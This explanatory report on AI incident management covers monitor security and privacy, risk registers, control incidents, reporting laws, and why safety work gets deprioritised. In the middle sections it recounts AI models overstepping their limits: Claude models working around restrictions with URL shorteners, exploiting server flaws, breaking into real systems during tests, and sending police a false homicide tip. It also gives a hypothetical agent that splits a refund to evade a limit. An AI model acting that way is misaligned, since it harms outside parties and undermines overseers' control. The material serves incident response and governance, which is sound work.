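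Securing a monitor means protecting its settings and logs from accidental or deliberate changes. Henry reports that METR, which investigated the July break-in, found altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones. The basic precaution is to keep logs where the agent has no permission to change them and compare them with independent records. For example, the shop can check its agent's log against the payment company's statement.

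A monitor that passes its tests this month may fail next year, after the model, the users or the attackers have changed. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. The proof extends to AI the logic Kurt Gödel used to show that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It gives teams a theoretical reason to keep working on security after launch. But the clinics cannot use a general proof to decide whether to test weekly or monthly, or what share of missed messages to accept. They should at least repeat their tests after each model update, and whenever a drift alarm shows that the messages have changed.

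More detailed advice may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

The false alarms are also a privacy problem. If the chatbot company reviews every alarm, its employees read about 5,000 harmless sessions a day, or 1.8 million a year. Many will be about illness, sex, debt or family quarrels, because a classifier is more likely to flag such conversations. The second-stage check cuts the number to about 36,500 a year, which protects users' privacy as well as saving wages.

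Users may not realise that anyone can read what they type. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page from a website that tracks companies' terms, says that Anthropic's safeguards team may review what users write, so conversations with Claude are not private from the company. Any provider that investigates misuse would find it hard to avoid similar reviews. But people who learn about these reviews may share less. A patient who fears that strangers will read about a drinking problem may leave it out of a message to the clinics, and the assistant may then misjudge how urgent the message is.

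The logs are a hazard too, since someone could steal them or an employee could browse them out of curiosity. They belong in the risk register, with an owner and a deletion date. The clinics could remove names before review, show the reviewer only the flagged passage and a few messages around it, and record who opened each file. They also need to find out whether their supplier keeps its own copies, because two companies may be monitoring the same patient.

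Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool for reading a model's internal activity could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model had inferred it from context. A monitor installed to detect dangerous behaviour could therefore record personal details that the user never stated.

Some of the most useful monitoring for slow harm is also the most intrusive. To notice that a user has become steadily more dependent, the company has to link months of conversations to one person, although deleting them after a week would be better for privacy. It could delete the conversations and store only the weekly count of days and the running total, which are enough for the alarm. But the total is still sensitive information about a person's state of mind. The company could let users choose whether to be monitored this way, but those who most need it may be the least likely to accept.

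## What should happen once a risk or an incident is found?

The shop knows that banks return about 12 refunds a month and that some of the affected customers may need the money for rent. But its register entry still has no owner, no new control and no review date, so those customers are no better off. The shop has to decide what to do about this hazard and how it will respond when the agent causes a problem nobody predicted.

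### Six ways to deal with a known risk

| Option | What the shop could do about returned refunds |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Hold the agent's confirmation message until the bank has had time to return the money |
| Restrict it | Let the agent refund only recent orders, since customers are more likely to have closed the account behind an old one |
| Add a safeguard | Alert a member of staff whenever a bank returns a refund |
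| Warn users | Ask customers to get in touch if the money doesn't arrive |
| Delay release | Switch off automatic refunds until a fix is ready |
| Accept the residual risk | Change nothing, and record why |

Safety engineers prefer these options in roughly this order. ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts safer design first, then protective devices, then information for users, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act has a similar sequence.

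The main reason is that the options lower down need more things to go right every time. Once the shop has changed when the confirmation goes out, the change works without anyone having to notice anything. An alert helps only if the software sends it and somebody acts on it. If the software sends 95% of the alerts and staff act on 90% of those, the shop reaches about ten of the 12 customers. If half the customers read a warning and half of those remember to check their accounts, the warning helps three of the 12. A warning also leaves the work to the customer who has lost money.

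Delay is hard to place in the order because it protects everyone while it lasts, but helps afterwards only if somebody uses the time to make a better fix. Acceptance comes last because it does nothing for the customer, though it can be the right choice when every remaining control costs far too much or does more harm than it prevents. The entry should then give the reason, the name of the person who accepted the risk and a review date.

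The order is rough because removing one hazard can create another. If the shop stopped the agent from making refunds, staff would have to process 6,000 a month by hand, and thousands of customers might wait longer so that 12 could avoid a misleading message.

Removing a risk is usually cheapest before a company has bought anything. In guidance written with agencies in four other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including cutting low-value processes altogether. If a third of the shop's refunds are for clothes that don't fit, a better size chart might prevent more trouble than any change to the agent.

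A deployer has fewer options than a developer. Ziosi and colleagues sort mitigations for frontier AI into four levels: the training data, the model, the system around it and the wider ecosystem. The shop rents its model, so it mostly works on the system. It can write "never refund more than £200" in the agent's instructions or have the payment software reject larger refunds. The instruction is like a warning because it depends on the model following it every time. The payment software would reject a larger refund even if the model ignored the instruction.

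### The refund agent's completed register entry

The shop decides to remove the misleading message and add an alert, because customers whose refunds fail still need another way to get their money. The shop can now fill in the second half of the entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | Severity 3 of 5; about 12 cases a month, or 0.2% of refunds, and perhaps 30 in January |
| Owner | The head of customer service |
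| New controls | The agent waits three working days before it confirms a refund; the payment company sends the shop a daily list of returned payments |
| Trigger | Any refund on the list |
| Action | A member of staff contacts the customer and pays the money another way |
| Deadline | Both controls working by 31 December; after that, contact within one working day of each return |
| Test of the fix | Ten refunds to a closed test account, followed by a check of January's bank records |
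| Residual risk | Customers with closed accounts still wait several days for their money |
| Accepted by | The finance director, because the shop cannot know in advance which accounts have closed |
| Review | 1 March, and after any change of model or payment company |

The entry needs a second trigger for the hazard as a whole. If banks return more than 0.4% of refunds in a month, twice the usual share, the head of customer service should find out why within a week. The cause may be unrelated to the agent, such as a large bank replacing its customers' account numbers.

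The test measures what happens to the customer, because a developer could truthfully report that both controls were installed while the daily list went to an employee who had left. In each of the ten trials, the agent must not send a confirmation, and a member of staff must contact the customer by the end of the next working day. Ten successes out of ten would still be consistent with a failure rate of about a quarter, so the shop also checks that each returned refund in January's records has a matching record of contact and a second payment that arrived.

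The number of returned refunds is a poor measure of whether the fix worked. Neither control stops a bank from returning money, so the number could stay at 12 a month even if the fix works perfectly. It could also fall by chance if the fix has no effect.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The risk register covers only problems that somebody has foreseen, so the shop also needs a plan for incidents that nobody expected. The most detailed American guidance on incidents caused by AI agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA. It followed a summer in which, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites.

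The guidance defines a control incident as one that involves significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Those limits must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

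Suppose the shop owes a customer a £300 refund. The agent can't pay that much at once, so it makes two refunds of £150 without asking anyone. This is a control incident if the limit was meant to have a person review large refunds, even though the customer gets the right amount. If the payment software blocks the second refund, it is probably a near-miss. If the customer tricks the agent into splitting the payment, the shop should treat it as a security incident rather than a control incident or near-miss, because the instruction came from an adversary.

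The returned refunds aren't control incidents either, because the agent did what the shop had told it to. An ordinary company therefore needs a broader log than the guidance describes, one that includes harm an agent causes while following instructions.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, whose source is an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, whose target is an information system. One event can be both, for example when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or emails a stranger may cause only a control incident.

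What counts as "significant" is largely a matter of judgement. The guidance recommends that organisations establish indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses before any occur, but it provides no severity scale and lists severity scores as an area for future work. The shop could start with three severity levels.

| Level | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent tried to break a limit and another control stopped it | Record it the same day; the owner reviews it within a week |
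| 2 | The agent broke a limit, and the effect is small and has ended | Call the owner within an hour; contact anyone affected the same day |
| 3 | The effect is large or continuing, or the agent has contacted a public authority without permission | Withdraw the agent's permissions at once; call a director; tell suppliers the same day |

These levels are easier to agree on before an incident than during one, when the person choosing the level may also have approved the launch. The rating should also take account of what could easily have happened. If the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger and the email bounces, only luck prevented the disclosure, and the next one may be delivered.

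### The false tip to Philadelphia police

One week before CyberScoop reported on the guidance, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several cases that closely matched the guidance's subject. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They had also used URL shorteners to evade limits on their tool for fetching web pages.

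The tasks were unrelated to hacking and included web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

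The case that drew the most criticism began on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

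The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

### Anthropic's response, set against the guidance

The five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) help show where Anthropic's arrangements worked and where they failed, although Anthropic could not have followed the guidance because the agencies had not yet published it.

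For the preparation stage, the guidance recommends instructions that clearly state a task's scope and any restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures, but it also relies on training and classifiers because people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

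Better wording would have helped, but the guidance also recommends technical limits that don't depend on wording. An agent should have only the access its task requires, and should reach the network through a monitored gateway, if possible with a list of approved sites. Such a list is hardly practical when the task sends the agent to random pages, but a gateway could still have let the agent read pages while blocking it from sending anything. That would have stopped the tip.

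Anthropic took 81 days to find the tip and call the police. The Philadelphia police called the delays in both finding and reporting it "unacceptable". Better monitoring can help a company find problems sooner, but it also needs someone with the authority to report them promptly.

The guidance also recommends a way for outsiders to report incidents. This would not have helped here, because the police had no reason to suspect that an AI system had written a message in their spam folder. A reporting channel would be more useful if agents that act on other people's websites identified themselves and gave a contact address.

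Anthropic had already learned from more serious cases that a search of its own records can miss an incident. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other incidents as severe.

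That wider search is reassuring about break-ins. It also shows that investigators should first check in any investigation whether the company has all the records, because they cannot learn what happened in a missing transcript by carefully reading the 141,000 they have.

The guidance for the response stage has one practice on collecting, retaining and analysing evidence and another on mitigating and shutting down the activity. The order of the two matters if shutting an agent down also deletes its working files. In that case, the shop could withdraw the agent's permission to pay and send emails, copy its logs, and then switch it off. If money is still leaving, the shop should stop the payments first, even though it may lose some evidence.

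Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although it considered the impact of the cases that led to this minimal. A narrower restriction would have required it to know which other evaluations were safe. The suspension also makes tests less like ordinary use. According to its account of its security work, Anthropic had also built a faster response to escape attempts and unexpected internet access, in which a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

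CyberScoop reports that the guidance calls for a "shut down policy" for when a company should take a model or test offline. Executives should also be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. That makes it harder for a team with a deadline to restart its own agent.

Recovery means verifying and strengthening containment before any agent resumes work. Anthropic says it will restore access when it has confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a condition for restarting, but it sets no numerical threshold. A stricter version might require the monitors to catch at least 95 of 100 planted form submissions and alert a person within ten minutes. Anthropic had already set conditions for teams after the summer's break-ins, when each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous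 role, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Monitoring alone would not remove the cause. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Testing that change separately would be sensible, because a good monitor could otherwise hide the model's continued attempts to submit forms.

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Anthropic did all three. It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and published its report two days after telling the Philadelphia police. It withheld the names of organisations, partly because they asked and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

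The harm from the tip can fairly be called small, since the website's spam filter, rather than anything Anthropic had done, kept detectives from reading it. In their statement, the police referred to "real victims, grieving families and investigators" and said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The tip would be level 3 on the shop's scale, regardless of how little harm it did.

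The guidance recommends independent external auditors. CyberScoop reports that critics also think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR, and question why they don't use established incident response firms. A serious case probably needs both kinds of organisation, because a conventional firm knows how to preserve evidence and trace an intrusion, while METR's staff are more likely to understand why a model did something that nobody asked for.

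### Gaps that NIST's workshop identified

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, before most of these cases came to light, and later published what participants had told it as Internal Report 8621. NIST lists several areas for future work, which amount to a list of what organisations lack:

- an updated version of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents
- resources to help model developers prepare
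- better methods of monitoring and collecting evidence
- ways to share information about incidents
- clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users

The October guidance fills part of the second gap, but mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, describe two planned workstreams. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, and the other would produce recommendations for AI misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety. A shop that loses track of refunds, or a chatbot company whose users become dependent, may therefore still have little guidance to follow when both are finished.

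### When developer, deployer and vendor are different companies

The last item on NIST's list matters most to ordinary companies, because few control every part of the system they use. Suppose the shop buys its agent from a software vendor, which built it on a developer's model. After a model update, the agent starts splitting large refunds.

The shop should act first, because within minutes it can withdraw the agent's permission to pay. It also has to contact its customers, since nobody else knows who they are. The vendor can change the agent's instructions or return to the older model, and should check whether its other customers have the same problem. Only the developer can correct the model and warn other vendors. None of them should wait for agreement on who was at fault.

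Each company sees a different part of the problem, and any of them could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. The shop sees odd refunds but does not know that the model was updated. The vendor knows about the update but may not see the payments, and the developer may see a slight change in how often its model uses a tool. The payment company sees two £150 refunds and does not know there was a limit.

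Delays also add up. If the developer has 72 hours to tell the vendor about a fault and the vendor has another 72 to tell the shop, the shop may not hear about it for six days. At October's rate, its agent will have made about 1,200 refunds by then.

Contracts can shorten this. CISA's cybersecurity goals recommend that contracts require vendors to notify customers of security incidents and vulnerabilities within a set time based on the risk. The shop should ask for a similar clause covering harmful model behaviour, which a vendor may not regard as a security incident. The clause should also require notice before model updates, a phone number answered at weekends, and a minimum period for keeping logs. If a company had deleted its logs after 60 days, no transcript of the Philadelphia tip would have been left when the police heard about it.

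The shop also has to send information to the developer. A report that "the agent did something strange with refunds" gives the developer very little to work with, so the shop should include the time, the model version, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the relevant messages with customers' names removed.

Information also gets lost between large developers and the companies they work with. All four break-ins that Anthropic assessed happened in evaluations built by the same partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies.

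A written agreement about who disconnects the test environment from the internet would help, but an automatic check before each run would be better. Software could try to reach an outside address from within the environment and block the run if it succeeded. The check would take seconds and catch the mistake whichever company made it.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The main reporting duties fall on providers and developers, and those duties differ considerably.

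| | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
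| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Usually within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
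| What becomes public | No automatic publication | No automatic publication | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Yearly reports from the office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The code of practice that accompanies Article 55 sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer that follows it sends a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report can be incomplete, which is sensible because the developer is unlikely to know the full cause of a death after ten days.

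California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if these cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's law uses a similar definition.

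A developer may therefore have to report a death in one place but not in another. If a user died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the developer might have to report it under Article 55, provided there was enough evidence that the chatbot had contributed. California would probably not require a report, because the death involved neither stolen model weights nor loss of control, and fell far short of the state's threshold for a catastrophe.

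The Philadelphia tip would probably not count under any of the three laws, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. The public might never have heard about the tip if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it. Even when an incident is reportable, the public may see little of it, because California exempts individual reports from its public records law. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report frankly, but a vendor or deployer that uses the same model can't learn much from an anonymised summary published a year later.

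The shop has no duty to report under any of these laws, because it doesn't develop frontier models or provide a high-risk system. Other laws may still apply. For example, if its agent emails one customer's address to another, UK and EU data protection law generally requires the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

All these deadlines share a weakness: they start only when a company becomes aware of an incident or establishes that one has happened. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months later, and a 15-day limit would have started only then. A company that looks less carefully will also have fewer incidents to report. The shop can set itself a second deadline that starts when the incident happens. If its target is to find 90% of level 3 incidents within a day, it can plant a few test incidents each quarter and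 time how long they take to reach somebody who can switch the agent off.

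## Why does safety work stay low on engineering priority lists?

The shop has set a deadline of 31 December to fix its refund messages, but the engineers who will do the work have other jobs, most of which bring in money. A company can find a risk, rate it sensibly and choose a good control, then leave the control unbuilt for years because other work always comes first.

### The cost-of-delay score

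Many software teams rank jobs by their cost of delay divided by the weeks of work they take. The cost of delay is what the company loses for each week a job waits.

Suppose job A costs *a* for each week of delay and takes *s* weeks, while job B costs *b* and takes *t* weeks. If the team does A first, B waits *s* weeks, which costs *b* × *s*. If it does B first, A waits *t* weeks, which costs *a* × *t*. Starting with A is cheaper when *b* × *s* is less than *a* × *t*, that is, when *a*/*s* is greater than *b*/*t*. The job with the higher score on this ratio should therefore go first.

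Suppose a vendor that follows this rule sells refund agents to online shops and has one engineer free. The engineer could spend two weeks either building a feature that lets the agent handle exchanges, which would earn $50,000 a week, or fixing a flaw that has a 1% chance each year of exposing shoppers' payment details and causing $20 million in harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, or about $3,850 a week. If the vendor would pay for only a tenth of that, because shoppers and banks bear the rest, each week's delay in fixing the flaw costs it about $385, compared with $50,000 for each week's delay in building the feature.

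| Job | Cost of a week's delay | Weeks of work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange feature | $50,000 | 2 | 25,000 |
| Fix, counting all the harm | $3,850 | 2 | About 1,900 |
| Fix, counting the vendor's tenth | $385 | 2 | About 190 |

A law that made the vendor pay for all the harm would shrink the gap from 130-fold to 13-fold, but the feature would still rank above the fix. The fix would rank equally only if the chance of a leak were 13% a year or the work took about six hours.

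Building the feature before fixing the flaw is defensible once. Leaving the flaw open for two more weeks adds about $7,700 in expected harm, while fixing it first gives up $100,000 in revenue. But in two weeks the product team will probably have another feature ready, and the fix will have to wait again. After five years of these individually reasonable decisions, the chance that the leak has happened is about 5%.

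The score also doesn't show whether a job is worth doing at all. If two weeks of an engineer's time cost $10,000, the fix pays for itself in under three weeks when the vendor counts all the harm, and in about six months when it counts only the tenth that falls on itself. The vendor would gain by paying a second engineer to do it, but a ranked list for one engineer doesn't show this because it only compares the fix with features.

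A vendor can move the fix ahead of the feature by allowing no new release of the agent until the flaw is closed. Under that rule, the feature goes on sale after four weeks whichever job the engineer does first. Doing the fix first closes the flaw two weeks earlier without losing revenue, so even a vendor that bears only a tenth of the harm would choose it. The rule has to cover every release of the product, because if it applied only to the exchange feature, the engineer could work on another feature and leave the flaw open.

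Few managers seem to write such numbers down. In their interviews for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) noted that companies never state the trade-offs as explicit values, only as questions such as how long a team can work on something. Managers who never see the 190 can't question whether it should be 1,900.

### The University of Manchester interviews

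Engineers describe much the same situation. *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) analyses interviews with AI and software engineers from startups, large technology companies, financial services and university research teams. It uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from what participants say instead of testing a prior hypothesis.

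The main category was "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Engineers knew about the harms their systems could cause and often wanted to prevent them, but their concern did not change the outcome. This held for all participants, whatever their experience, specialism or type of employer. The analysis identifies five mechanisms, which might look like this at the vendor.

| Mechanism | Possible example at the vendor |
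|---|---|
| Responsibility fragmentation | The engineer who maintains the payment code has never spoken to a shopper |
| Compliance displacement | The team completes a privacy checklist and doesn't discuss the flaw |
| Incentive misalignment | Managers praise the team that released exchanges early |
| Financial displacement | An engineer who used to argue for fixes gives up after several years of sales targets |
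| Skill mismatch | A programmer has to decide how much risk to shoppers is fair, with no training for it |

In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), participants described deadline pressure, and many felt unable to implement the safeguards they had in mind. The researchers call the result "compliance theatre", in which organisations signal their commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. One participant said all of the concerns were valid but "none of them get raised".

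Interviews like these are good evidence of how a concern gets lost, but weak evidence of how often this happens. Engineers who agree to talk about ethics may be more frustrated than their colleagues, and most people would rather blame their employer than themselves. The researchers plan a larger survey, which should help make the sample more representative if it also reaches engineers who are content.

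Vlasceanu says that training individual engineers harder won't make the difference, but this is open to dispute. Two of the researchers behind a survey of more than 500 working engineers report in The Conversation that those with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one. The survey wasn't limited to people who build AI, and engineers who took such courses may have cared more to begin with. Vlasceanu and the researchers could also both be right, since an engineer can act on an issue without the product changing.

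### Harm to outsiders, and prevention that nobody sees

One explanation for the low priority is that most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Interviews that Wang and colleagues held in 2023 with 16 practitioners from 13 companies support this. They asked what had led employers to put more resources into responsible AI (a term that covers fairness, ethics and bias), and every participant mentioned fear of bad press. Bad press doesn't increase the harm to the public, but it makes the company bear some of it, so a company that responds strongly to headlines was probably not taking all of the harm into account before.

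The possibility of a lawsuit has a similar effect, and a company may fear more than the damages. One participant pointed out that even a weak case could go far enough to force the company to hand over documents that might be embarrassing. The vendor might therefore take a leak more seriously than it would if it considered only its tenth of $20 million.

Losses to outsiders can't fully explain why safety work ranks low, because the vendor's fix still ranks far below the feature even when the vendor counts every dollar of harm.

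Prevention is also hard to see. If the engineer fixes the flaw, there is no incident to point to, and in 99 years out of 100 there would have been none anyway. By contrast, the colleague who built the exchange feature can show a revenue chart at the next review. Much of the research on this predates current models, but the problem persists. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found three main barriers: product launches took precedence over everything else, ethics was difficult to quantify, and frequent reorganisations made teams lose what they had learned.

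Practitioners have partly overcome the invisibility of prevented failures by pointing to failures that happened elsewhere. Six of the 16 whom Wang and colleagues interviewed said a list of other companies' public failures was useful, and one called it the most effective thing they had tried. The vendor could go further and pay a tester to extract fake payment details from a copy of its own system. A manager who has watched this happen in ten minutes may no longer see the leak as an abstract 1% chance.

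Awareness of AI's harms does less to raise the priority of safety work when enthusiasm for the product grows at the same time. Most participants said that generative AI had made people more aware of the harms AI can cause, but in many cases excitement about using it grew more. One said that generative AI had "mostly pushed the innovation impulse".

### Owners without authority

When dozens of people contribute to a product that causes harm, each can honestly say that somebody else was responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, argues that developers are central to the business of AI but marginalised as moral agents, and that this has allowed them not to think about their own responsibilities. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) reviewed the literature and found that modularity, dividing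 a system into parts that different people build, is one of four common barriers to responsible practice. The developers Gao and colleagues interviewed fit this description, since half relied on their model suppliers to take precautions.

Naming an owner in the risk register is an obvious and easy remedy, but the owner also needs a way to get the work done. The people companies hire to look after AI ethics often lack one. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had little authority over products and depended on informal relationships and support from senior managers. Their aims often conflicted with the product team's features and deadlines.

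Ethics staff did persuade product teams when they could argue that a regulation required the change or that the problem was a product defect. Other concerns made little progress, so Ahlawat and colleagues call the ethics work that remains "minimum viable ethics". Both arguments apply to the vendor's leak, but neither applies when a user gradually comes to depend on a chatbot, because the product works as intended and few rules cover such dependence. The arguments that work best inside companies therefore favour harms that already get the most attention.

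Of the causes considered so far, lack of authority has the most consistent support. It appears in the interviews from 2024 and 2026, and Ruster's review lists "power to act" as another of its four barriers. But most of this evidence comes from people who do safety and ethics work or sympathise with it. A product manager might say that some of them asked for more than the risk justified.

OpenAI's recent history shows that a safety team can be insecure even when the company has publicly promised to support it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (Axios, 2024) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's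 president, Greg Brockman, replied that they didn't yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team's successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, after 16 months.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint objects that safety teams now report to Glaese, the vice president in charge of both functions, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. It quotes Chen's memo on the merger, which says that the demands on safety are increasing and that release cycles "have come down greatly". The Next Web quotes the case for the merger, which is that safety would have a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a serious argument, because people who join a project only at the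 end can do little except object. But it depends on whether Glaese can and does delay a launch when safety and research conflict, and the organisation chart doesn't show that.

### The autumn departures

Two resignations brought the complaint about priorities to a much wider public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

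Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call it fake, so his complaint was narrower than some headlines suggested. He also had little to gain from making it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

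Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also says he believes Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their agreement makes the episode better evidence than a resignation alone, because people who leave a company are usually its unhappiest employees.

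David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he said that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought OpenAI was moving from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He wanted frontier developers to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

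He mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

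Robinson's point also applies to the cost-of-delay score. Fixing problems as they appear works well when each failure is small and teaches the team something, as with the shop's 12 returned refunds. When even one failure would be unacceptable, the team has to make the fix before it has the evidence that would have raised the fix's priority.

### The July letter and the race between developers

Frontier developers mention competition more than any other cause. On 28 July 2026, employees of several of these companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone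 to slow down now.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". So the companies' leaders largely agreed with the employees about the problem, which is unusual for a staff petition, and the petition relies on someone else to solve it.

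Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Invented payoffs for one developer, where higher numbers are better, show how it works.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 4 | 1 |

The developer gains a point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

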